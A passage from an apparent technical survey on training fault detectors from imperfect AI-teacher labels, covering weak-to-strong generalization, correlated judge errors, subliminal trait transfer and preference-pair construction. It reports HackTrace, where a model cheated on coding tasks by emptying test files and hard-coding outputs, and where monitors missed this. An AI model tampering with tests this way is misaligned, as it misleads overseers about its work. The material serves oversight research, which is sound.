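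The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. For example, if the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the student would reach 80% with true labels, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20% even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing to more than 40%. When the students were reward models for ChatGPT, the case closest to the pipeline, they usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

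One of the paper's smaller experiments separates copying from correction. The researchers took a language model's activations on science questions and trained teachers that could use only some of the features. Students with access to all the features could therefore reproduce a teacher's verdicts exactly, and they barely improved on their teachers. The researchers then randomly flipped some of the true labels until the labels were only as accurate as the teachers. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. Students trained on those labels ended up close to that teacher's accuracy, so they had averaged out the random errors and copied the systematic ones.

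In a related test, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest prompts. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's natural mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. OpenAI's researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting other models' errors when data is limited, but they warn that future models may be much better at imitation.

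Students that write text instead of classifying it also correct some of their teacher's errors and copy others. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) trained larger models on answers written by smaller ones, for tasks in mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. The larger models beat the smaller ones on every task but still copied some of their errors, and they did much worse than models trained on correct answers.

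Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of copying for a simple kind of student, one that makes the best possible linear fit to the teacher's labels. They split the teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Its mean squared error is therefore

(representable part of the teacher's error) + (part of the truth that the student cannot represent)

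The student beats the teacher when the error it filters out is larger than the true signal it loses. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The most accurate teacher can therefore be the wrong choice for a given detector. Filtering also can't supply what the teacher never had. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a related analysis of linear models, finds that whatever the teacher's features lack limits how well the student can perform.

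### Rare groups in the data

The mix of examples also matters. Image classifiers often learn to associate cows with pastures and camels with deserts, and then misclassify a cow in a desert. Images with such unusual combinations form a minority group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when this group's share differs between the teacher's training data and the unlabeled data that the teacher labels for the student.

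Let a be the minority share in the teacher's training data and u the share in the unlabeled data. The result is simplest when teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways, the student has plenty of labels, and half the test examples come from each group. The two errors are then proportional to

teacher: p + (0.5 − a)²·d

student: 1 + (u − a)²·d

Here d measures how far apart the groups are, and p, which is at least 2, grows with the number of group features that the teacher mixes into its predictions. If u equals a, the student's error is proportional to 1 and the teacher's to at least 2, so the student is always more accurate. If a is 0.4 and u is 0.1, the teacher's error is proportional to p + 0.01d and the student's to 1 + 0.09d, so the student is less accurate whenever d is greater than 12.5(p − 1). More labels don't help, since these formulas already assume that the student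 has plenty.

The teacher's predictions are, on average, most reliable on the mix of groups it was trained on. A student that cannot represent the teacher's group features learns the teacher's average error over the student's own data, and this error grows as the mix of groups in that data moves away from the teacher's.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets: Waterbirds, BFFHQ, ImageNet-9 and BG-COCO, which they built. In Waterbirds, the type of bird matches the type of background in 95% of the training images. They used pretrained image models as teachers and students and trained only the final layer. With a teacher trained on balanced data, students gained more as the unlabeled data became more balanced. With a teacher trained on the original, unbalanced data, students gained on all four datasets when the unlabeled data had the same imbalance, but balancing the unlabeled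 data reduced the gain.

If this carries over to text, the detector may correct the teacher less when a developer fills the seed with a rare language or topic that the teacher knows little about. Developers will find the result hard to apply precisely, since they rarely know what mix of data a general-purpose language model was trained on.

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require identifying the groups. After the first round of training, the student keeps only the examples it is most confident about and trains on them again with a loss of (1 − r^q)/q, where r is the probability it gives to the teacher's label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The ordinary logarithmic loss grows without limit as r approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate training. The new loss never exceeds 1/q. Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative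 gains of 4.3% to 11.7%, depending on the dataset.

Part of the benefit came from discarding minority examples when the unlabeled data contained more of them than the teacher's training data did. That is risky for a detector of rare faults. If it confidently labels a rare fault as good, the wrong label is kept, and if it is unsure, one of its few examples is thrown away.

### A family of cheating labeled as honest

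*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test for a detector of faults, because its first set of labels missed whole families of faults. The team collected 173,561 attempts by the language model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. In one setting the model could edit both its solution and the tests, so it could cheat by weakening or deleting tests. In the other it could edit only its solution, but could still cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 acted as the teacher and judged whether an attempt took such a shortcut.

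The mistake came from filtering the attempts before GPT-5.4 judged them. To save effort, the researchers sent it only attempts that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and only if the solution had at least 20 characters. They labeled everything else negative, meaning no shortcut. But the model had often emptied the test file and written no solution. A later check of 1,000 randomly sampled unjudged attempts from the first setting found 104 shortcuts, 99 of them of this type. GPT-5.4 then judged all 4,292 attempts of this type and labeled 95.5% of them shortcuts. The original labels had missed 30% of all shortcuts in the training data for that setting.

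The researchers had already trained several detectors on the flawed labels. They then tested how well these detectors told emptied tests from honest failures, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut scores higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | How it works | AUC on emptied tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed readouts | Linear classifiers on the model's activations, averaged over the text or taken from the last token | 0.16 |
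| Self-report probe | Linear classifiers on the activations after the model reads its files and a scripted "Yes" to whether it responded truthfully | 0.20 |
| MultiMax | Scores every token from its activations and averages the eight highest scores | 0.80 |

The fixed readouts and the self-report probe had learned the wrong label so well that they rated emptied tests as more honest than real attempts. MultiMax was trained on the same labels but mostly corrected the mistake, possibly because it picks out the most suspicious tokens, and emptying a test file may share some of those with the kinds of tampering GPT-5.4 had flagged. Jiang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

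The filter had also hidden failed attempts at hard-coding, because these neither passed the tests nor changed them. Yet MultiMax and a similar detector ranked these attempts above honest failures with AUCs of 0.993 and 0.991. The expansion theorem may explain this, since a failed attempt at hard-coding looks much like a successful one, and the seed contained more than 12,000 correctly labeled shortcuts in this setting, most of them successful. Fewer of those shortcuts closely resembled an emptied test file with no solution.

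In another experiment from the same project, the definition of the fault caused the mistake. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to flag only successful exploits, those that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, so every failed shortcut counted as negative. Using only data from the setting with editable tests, a detector on the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.44 at recognizing shortcut attempts in general, and the self-report probe reached 0.18. With the same number of positive examples but labels for attempts instead of successes, they reached 0.94 and 0.99.

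Removing the failed shortcuts from the training data raised the scores only to 0.51 and 0.65. So a teacher that abstains on a family of faults can do less harm than one that labels them wrongly, but correct labels work much better.

### Choosing and training the detector

In these results, representation matters at least as much as capacity. The word-count student in the film example was simple but could copy its teacher perfectly because its input included the exact cue the teacher used. OpenAI's larger students had far more capacity and copied fewer mistakes. In *HackTrace*, the fixed readouts and MultiMax read activations from the same language model but summarized them differently. A developer therefore has good reason to train several detectors that differ in their inputs and in how they combine those inputs, then compare the detectors on faults the teacher tends to miss.

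*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a teacher and a student that are linear models of the same form, with no regularization or early stopping. The student beats the teacher only if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels it learns too little, and with too many it copies the teacher's noise. In the setting of Liu and colleagues, a large number of labels is harmless because the student's features differ from the teacher's and keep filtering out the teacher's errors.

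Regularization and early stopping limit how closely the detector can fit the teacher's labels. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that in a simple type of neural network, the student's error at best shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. The improvement is smaller or absent if training stops at a different time or the target is more complicated. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training too much on a teacher's labels, and adds that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit what the student can achieve.

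OpenAI's researchers found that when the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to true labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping at the best point according to the teacher's labels. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test set to choose the stopping point, but they suggest that it is worth reserving a small set of independent labels for choosing when to stop.

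*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes another option, an extra loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than ordinary training. It also doesn't protect against the student's own wrong first guesses, because it reinforces those too.

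A developer can also try to remove wrong labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activations to learn which of the teacher's labels are reliable. A developer who uses a commercial model as the teacher normally can't access those activations.

### What a score against the teacher's labels cannot show

Developers usually hold back part of the seed and test the detector on it. If the teacher labeled that part too, the score measures agreement with the teacher, and correcting the teacher's mistakes does not raise the detector's score.

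In *HackTrace*, this score was misleading. On problems with editable tests, the self-report probe had an AUC of 0.989 against the original, flawed labels, compared with 0.976 for the fixed readouts and 0.973 for MultiMax. A developer choosing by these numbers would have ranked MultiMax last, although it was the only one of the three that classified most of the emptied tests as cheating.

Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabeled data cannot show whether a student has improved on its teacher. They construct two cases with the same inputs, teacher's labels and student, but different true labels. In the first case, the teacher's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training made things worse. In the second, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. Someone who has only the teacher's labels cannot tell which case they are in. A few true labels can settle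 the question, and Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many directions of disagreement remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

### What happens to faults A and B

Among the 1,000 answers from the invented model, the teacher caught 171 cases of fault A, missed 9, and wrongly flagged 24 good answers. If the missed cases resemble the caught ones, and the false alarms are scattered among similar good answers, a robust detector can correct all of these mistakes. But if fault B looks more like good answers than like fault A, the same detector will probably pass all 20 cases of B, including the 2 that the teacher caught.

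| Detector | Agreement with teacher | True accuracy | A caught | B caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the teacher | 100% | 94.9% | 95% | 10% |
| Corrects A and the false alarms, passes B | 96.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Makes no mistakes | 94.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle detector is clearly better than its teacher overall but worse on fault B. Ranking the three detectors by agreement with the teacher exactly reverses their true order.

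The expansion theorem leads to a similar conclusion. If no answer with fault B has a neighbor with fault A, the 171 correct labels on A can neighbor at most 9 of the teacher's 27 misses, which limits c to about 0.34. For the middle detector, the theorem then guarantees at best an error of 12.2% on faulty answers, a little below the teacher's 13.5%. The detector actually misses 10% of faulty answers, all of them with fault B. The theorem can't treat fault B as a separate class, because it requires the teacher to be right on more than half of each class, and the teacher misses 90% of the answers with fault B.

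The outcome could be different if fault B were close to fault A in the detector's representation, as failed and successful hard-coding apparently were in MultiMax's activations. The 171 correct labels on A could then outweigh the 18 wrong ones on B. The developer can't determine which has happened from the teacher's labels, but can by testing the detector on a few dozen answers that an expert has identified as having fault B.

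## Blind spots that teacher, detector and policy share

A developer who suspects that the teacher misses some kinds of fault may add a second AI teacher or choose a detector of a different design. Either helps only if the new model gets different answers wrong. Two models that each label 90% of answers correctly could mislabel the same answers or entirely different ones, and comparing their accuracy can't distinguish the two cases.

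### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most answers simply because both are usually right. A measure called error consistency corrects for this. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and err independently, then the share of answers on which both are right or both are wrong will be

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If the observed share is c_obs, then

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

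An error consistency of 0 means that the two models' errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 means that both models err on exactly the same questions. For two models with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 82%. If c_obs is 91%, error consistency is 0.5, and the second model also gets 55% of the questions wrong that the first model gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would get 10% of those questions wrong.

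Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend the measure to questions with several options. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They had nine AI judges decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered exam questions correctly. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is deserved, because models that resemble the judges also tend to be more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the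 test (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that the errors of popular models become more alike as the models become more capable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the share of cases in which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from one leaderboard, this share averaged 42%, while random choice among the wrong options would give 13%. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from another, it averaged 60%, against 33% for random choice. Some agreement above random is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader. The comparisons between pairs of models are more useful to a developer. With other features held constant, agreement was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company,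 and more accurate models agreed more even when they had different makers and architectures. Changing suppliers therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in errors.

Error consistency and φ both work for a seed labeled "faulty" or "good". φ is the ordinary correlation between two lists, one per model, that mark each answer as 1 if the model labeled it wrongly and 0 otherwise. The two measures give the same value if both models are equally accurate. Kim and colleagues' measure does not work for such a seed, because two wrong labels for the same answer are always identical.

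### Three labelers and a majority vote

Suppose that three labelers are each right 90% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Now suppose that the three labelers share half of their errors. All three are wrong on the same 5% of answers, and each is independently wrong on 5.26% of the rest, for a total error rate of 10% each. The majority vote is wrong on 0.8% of the rest, so its total error rate is 5% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 5.8%. If the labelers share all their errors, the majority vote is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single labeler.

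| Errors common to all labelers | Vote of three | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

With half the errors in common, going from three labelers to nine hardly helps, since no number of votes can remove the common 5%.

The middle row is the most realistic. Its φ of 0.47 between any two labelers is close to the average of 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports between frontier judges from different providers on RewardBench. Judges within Google's Gemini family were no more alike, at 0.40.

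Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of effective votes. The average of k votes whose errors correlate at φ fluctuates as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6.

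The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, as they were on 319 pairs, they were right only 90.9% of the time, so about one label in eleven would still have been wrong in a seed that kept only unanimous labels. Many of the pairs were ambiguous to people too, but Kohli attributes only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94% to shared difficulty, as measured by human disagreement. Weighting the judges better closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

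A majority vote can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

Majority voting makes a blind spot worse even when the teachers' errors are independent. If three teachers each flag 10% of the answers with fault B, a majority flags only 2.8% of them. Voting reinforces whatever most teachers do, and here most of them pass the fault. Flagging an answer when any of the three flags it would catch 27% of fault B but raise the false-alarm rate from 3% to 8.7%.

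### Classifiers and AI judges that make the same mistakes

A detector is usually a different kind of model from its teacher, so it might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this for two classifier-like models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It compared them with three ordinary AI judges, which reason before they answer, on 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels.

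The three judges gave 252 verdicts on 84 errors that Jev had made with high confidence. Of these verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have done so, based on how often the judges gave that answer in comparable cases. The judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

This limits what a developer can gain from a cascade, in which a cheap model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive judge. The cheap model's confident errors never reach the judge, and the judge would have repeated most of them anyway. Cascades that started with Jev and fell back on the three judges mainly saved money. They beat the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight.

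Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because the criteria may have been unclear. Several people had rated 72 of the items that Jev confidently got wrong, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of them. An OpenAI model also labeled part of the Decider's training data, and one of the three judges is closely related to that model. The pipeline's detector and teacher are linked even more closely, because the detector learns directly from the teacher's labels.

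### What students do with a teacher's bias

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested whether a teacher's resistance to misleading cues carries over to its student. They trained text and image teachers of several sizes, both with a standard method and with eight methods that discourage reliance on such cues, and then trained smaller students to match the teachers' outputs. They tested every model on ordinary examples and on hard ones where the cue points to the wrong answer. The difference between the two scores measures how much a model depends on the cue.

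Students generally did worse than their teachers on both kinds of example, and the smallest students depended more on shortcuts. Students learned best from teachers close to their own size, and a larger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest student under standard training, switching to a larger teacher widened the difference from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Cheng and colleagues also trained students of the same sizes without a teacher. These students did about as well on hard examples as those with a teacher, but worse on ordinary ones. This suggests that the students with a teacher lost robustness mainly because they were small, and that the teacher improved only their ordinary performance. A developer who tests a detector only on ordinary examples would see the improvement and miss the weakness on hard ones. Still, some students correctly answered hard examples that their teachers got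 wrong, much like the pseudolabel correction described earlier.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of weak teachers and strong students, students improved more on tasks where their errors initially differed more from the teacher's. A detector that starts out with different strengths from its teacher's therefore has more to contribute than one that resembles its teacher.

Even so, a student cannot learn what its teacher's labels leave out. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) study a simple neural network whose correct output depends partly on a factor the teacher cannot represent. They prove that as this factor's influence grows, the student's error relative to the teacher does not change, while its error relative to the truth rises.

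### Using the teacher to estimate the detector's errors

A teacher may also respond to the right feature but too weakly, a case between random errors and missing information. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proposes a method for this case. The student makes its own predictions on examples with true labels instead of copying the teacher's. The teacher learns to predict the student's errors, called residuals, and then estimates them on new, unlabeled examples. The student uses these estimates to correct itself, and the cycle repeats.

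Suppose the true value is 10 and the teacher always underestimates by 30%. A student that copies the teacher learns 7 and stays there. With residuals, the teacher instead estimates the student's remaining error. A student that starts at 0 has an error of 10, which the teacher estimates as 7, so the student moves to 7. The remaining error is 3, the teacher estimates 2.1, and the student moves to 9.1. The next round brings it to 9.73. The bias affects only the remaining error, which keeps shrinking.

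Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that, for a family of smoothing methods, copying the teacher can leave an error that no amount of data removes, while their method improves with more data at the best possible rate. Their method also did better in experiments on artificial data and on images whose distribution had shifted. But it needs true labels for some of the data and a teacher that the developer can retrain on the student's errors, which rules out most commercial models. It also wouldn't repair a complete blind spot, because a teacher that cannot distinguish fault B from good answers estimates that part of the error as zero in every round.

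### Subliminal learning

In all these cases, the student learns a mistake about the task itself. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, for instance, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A filter discards any output that contains more than numbers. A student with the same base model as the teacher trains on the remaining sequences and then names cats as its favorite animal more often.

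In Feng and colleagues' own runs with 25,800 sequences, the student chose the cat 3% of the time when training could change all its weights freely, and 87% of the time when they used a rank-1 adapter, which restricts how the weights can change. Penalties that keep the student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, though one might expect them to prevent it.

The shared base model matters because the change that gives a teacher its trait also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training a student with the same starting weights to reproduce those numbers can change its weights in a similar way, which also gives it the trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem along these lines by Cloud and colleagues, in which one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its subject,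 moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

Transfer between different models is possible but much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models on one another's numbers and counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When they differed in both initial weights and training-data order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student from a different model family gained nothing measurable from a teacher's hidden skill at counting letters, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for a control.

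Ordinary text is riskier than numbers. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which a preference passed between model families through answers to everyday instructions, apparently because faint traces of it remained after filtering.

### Hidden traits in labels and scores

Two experiments show that a judge's choices alone can carry a trait, so a detector might pass one to the policy even though it writes no text for the policy to imitate. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen 2.5 7B model write five number sequences per prompt. A second copy, prompted to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. The researchers labeled the sequence whose probability rose most under that prompt as chosen and the one whose probability rose least as rejected. Training on these pairs made the student model more favorable to the animal, and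 swapping the labels made it less favorable. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

The researchers compared each probability with that of a neutral judge, which isolated the bias far more cleanly than a real pipeline would. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) dropped this comparison and used the judge's full score as the reward. They trained small student models with GRPO to write invented words or numbers, and compared each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, text type and animals, they found that the student shifted toward the judge's animal. Replacing the scores with simple rankings did not measurably change the effect in the two combinations where they tried it.

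The shifts were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' actual answers rarely changed. Judges from the other model family produced no established transfer in any of the 46 combinations. Larger judges also produced none in the 16 combinations Kim and Choi tested, even when they came from the student's own family. The same design also worked for some less innocent traits. Judges prompted to like rude or harsh answers shifted how one of the students described itself, although its implied choices changed by at most about one percentage point.

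Even an output as narrow as a bare ranking can therefore carry more than judgments of quality through the pipeline. The concern is greatest when the developer builds the detector from the policy's own base model, which is convenient for probes and reward models. A KL penalty may not help. When Feng and colleagues ran DPO on preference pairs selected to fit a biased prompt, a larger β, meaning a stronger KL penalty, strengthened the transfer.

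The experiments do not show that a detector passes on its teacher's hidden traits. In both, the judge had the trait and scored each text by the probability it assigned to that text. A detector learns to predict fault labels, mostly on text the teacher did not write, and may never acquire the teacher's other traits. The students also wrote meaningless strings, so no real difference in quality competed with the bias. Ordinary wrong labels are enough to teach a blind spot like fault B, without any hidden channel.

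### Choosing a second source and testing it

A teacher from another model family is the easiest addition. It makes subliminal transfer less likely and may reduce the overlap in errors if the new teacher is different enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the number of effective votes on RewardBench from 1.88 to 3.83. But more effective votes do not guarantee a more accurate panel, because the added judges may be weaker. Models from different companies can also still make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

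A check that does not rely on a language model, such as an executed test, a database lookup or an expert's reading, is more likely to fail for different reasons. It can still have blind spots, as the hard-coded solutions in *HackTrace* showed.

Before relying on a vote, a developer can measure the overlap directly:

1. Collect independent labels for a sample of outputs that includes enough faulty ones.
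2. Mark where each judge is wrong, and calculate φ for each pair of judges, separately for faulty and good outputs.
3. Calculate the number of effective votes, and compare the vote's accuracy with that of the best single judge.
4. Read the faulty outputs that all the judges passed, and group them by kind.

Suppose the developer adds a second teacher with the same error rates as the teacher in the invented example, and the two err independently within each kind of fault. Of the 200 faulty answers, each teacher misses 27, and both miss about 17. If their errors were independent across all faulty answers, they would share fewer than 4 misses. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.56. About 16 of the 17 shared misses have fault B, so reading them would quickly reveal the blind spot. Flagging every answer that either teacher flags would raise the detection rate for fault B only from 10%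 to 19%. Instead adding a test that catches 60% of fault B and errs independently of the teacher would raise it to 64%.

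## Turning detector scores into preference data

A detector gives each response a flag or a score, but DPO trains on pairs of responses. The developer needs a rule for choosing two responses to a prompt and labeling one as better. How much damage the detector's errors do can depend heavily on this rule.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical rule. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model family, sampled four responses to each prompt and had another language model score them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit bias toward length.

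### A blind spot in pairs

The simplest rule uses only the detector's flags. If the detector flags just one response in a pair, the unflagged one is the chosen response. Otherwise the pair is a tie.

Suppose that the detector in the invented example flags responses at the teacher's rates (95% for fault A, 10% for fault B and 3% for good answers) and that its flags on the two responses in a pair are independent. When one response has fault A and the other has fault B, the detector prefers the one with fault B if it flags only the one with fault A, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of such pairs. It prefers the response with fault A in only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of them.

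| Pair | Number in 100,000 random pairs | Detector prefers first | Detector prefers second | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and A | 28,800 | 92.2% | 0.15% | 7.7% |
| Good and B | 3,200 | 9.7% | 2.7% | 87.6% |
| B and A | 720 | 85.5% | 0.5% | 14.0% |

In the other 67,280 pairs, both responses are of the same kind.

On average, these labels are very accurate. When the detector prefers one response in a pair with one good and one faulty answer, it prefers the good one 99.5% of the time. But in pairs that match fault B with a different kind of answer, B is chosen 702 times and rejected only 314 times, mostly because it is so often preferred to fault A. Good answers are still preferred to B more often than the reverse, but only because the detector flags B slightly more often than it flags good answers.

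What this does to the policy depends on whether the policy can write a good answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a formula for the ideal result of DPO:

π(1)/π(2) = π₀(1)/π₀(2) × [ γ/(1 − γ) ]^(1/β)

γ is the probability that response 1 wins the comparison. If we treat each kind of answer as a single response, leave out ties and set β to 1, the odds of a good answer over fault B grow by a factor of 3.6 (9.7/2.7), and the odds of B over A by a factor of 171 (85.5/0.5). A policy that starts with 80% good answers, 18% fault A and 2% fault B ends up with 99.3% good answers and 0.7% fault B. On a hard prompt, where it starts with only A (90%) and B (10%), it ends up with 95% fault B. Training on these data therefore makes the policy replace A with B wherever it can't produce a good answer. Real training doesn't reach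 this idealized result, but the smaller β of 0.1 that many developers use would make the idealized result even more extreme.

### Thresholds, continuous scores and ties

With flags alone, 68% of random pairs are ties. A continuous score avoids most of these ties. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss family of open models, an AI judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the developers average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, the score is 4.4.

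However, a continuous score also ranks responses that the detector can't tell apart. In the invented example, 87.6% of the pairs of a good answer and an answer with fault B are ties. If the developer breaks these ties with the detector's score, and the score favors the answer with fault B in 60% of them, that answer wins 55% of all the comparisons. It wins the majority once it wins 54% of the ties, so a slight bias toward something that often accompanies fault B, such as length, could reverse the preference.

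Most developers discard ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons after discarding them. Chen and colleagues tested keeping them. For translation, they had a model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored the versions with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations worse but kept the policy closer to the reference model. They found the same for summaries. The formula above may explain this, because if each side wins half the time, γ is 0.5 and the ideal policy keeps the reference model's ratio. When Chen and colleagues modified the loss to give ties their own probability, they could add tied pairs without losing quality.

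For the invented detector, keeping ties and giving each a random winner would have a mixed effect. The factor in favor of B over A would fall from 171 to 12, but the factor in favor of a good answer over B would also fall, from 3.6 to 1.15, leaving almost nothing of the correct lesson about fault B.

### Keeping only confident pairs

There is a good argument for keeping only pairs with a clear winner. *CAMEL* (2026) measured a reward model's confidence as the difference between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts and found that accuracy rose sharply with confidence. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a project on financial regulation, kept a pair only if three AI judges agreed on the winner and at least one scored the pair 1.5 or more points apart. Only 359 of 2,134 questions passed both tests.

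A wide gap also gives the policy more to learn from. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs with different score gaps and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers and the win rate is corrected for length. The chosen response scored two standard deviations above the prompt's average. The policy won 34.6% of comparisons when the rejected response scored one standard deviation above the average, and 48.2% when it scored two below.

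But a confidence filter doesn't remove a blind spot. If the detector confidently flags fault A and confidently passes fault B, the filter keeps pairs that favor an answer with B over an answer with A. It drops most pairs that compare a good answer with one that has fault B, because the detector gives both answers similar scores. The filter may therefore discard the few pairs that teach the policy to avoid B. *PORT* (2026) adds that filtering by a reward model's score gap brings in that model's own errors, and discards whole pairs even if only some of their tokens are at fault.

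Disagreement between sources of labels is also hard to interpret. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examines a reward model whose training data included 160,800 pairs with human labels. The model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of those pairs. The researchers also asked GPT-4 Turbo which response was more helpful or harmless. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training on them, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. Either the human labels in the second group are often wrong or the two models share an error. A filter that drops every contested pair does not distinguish between these possibilities.

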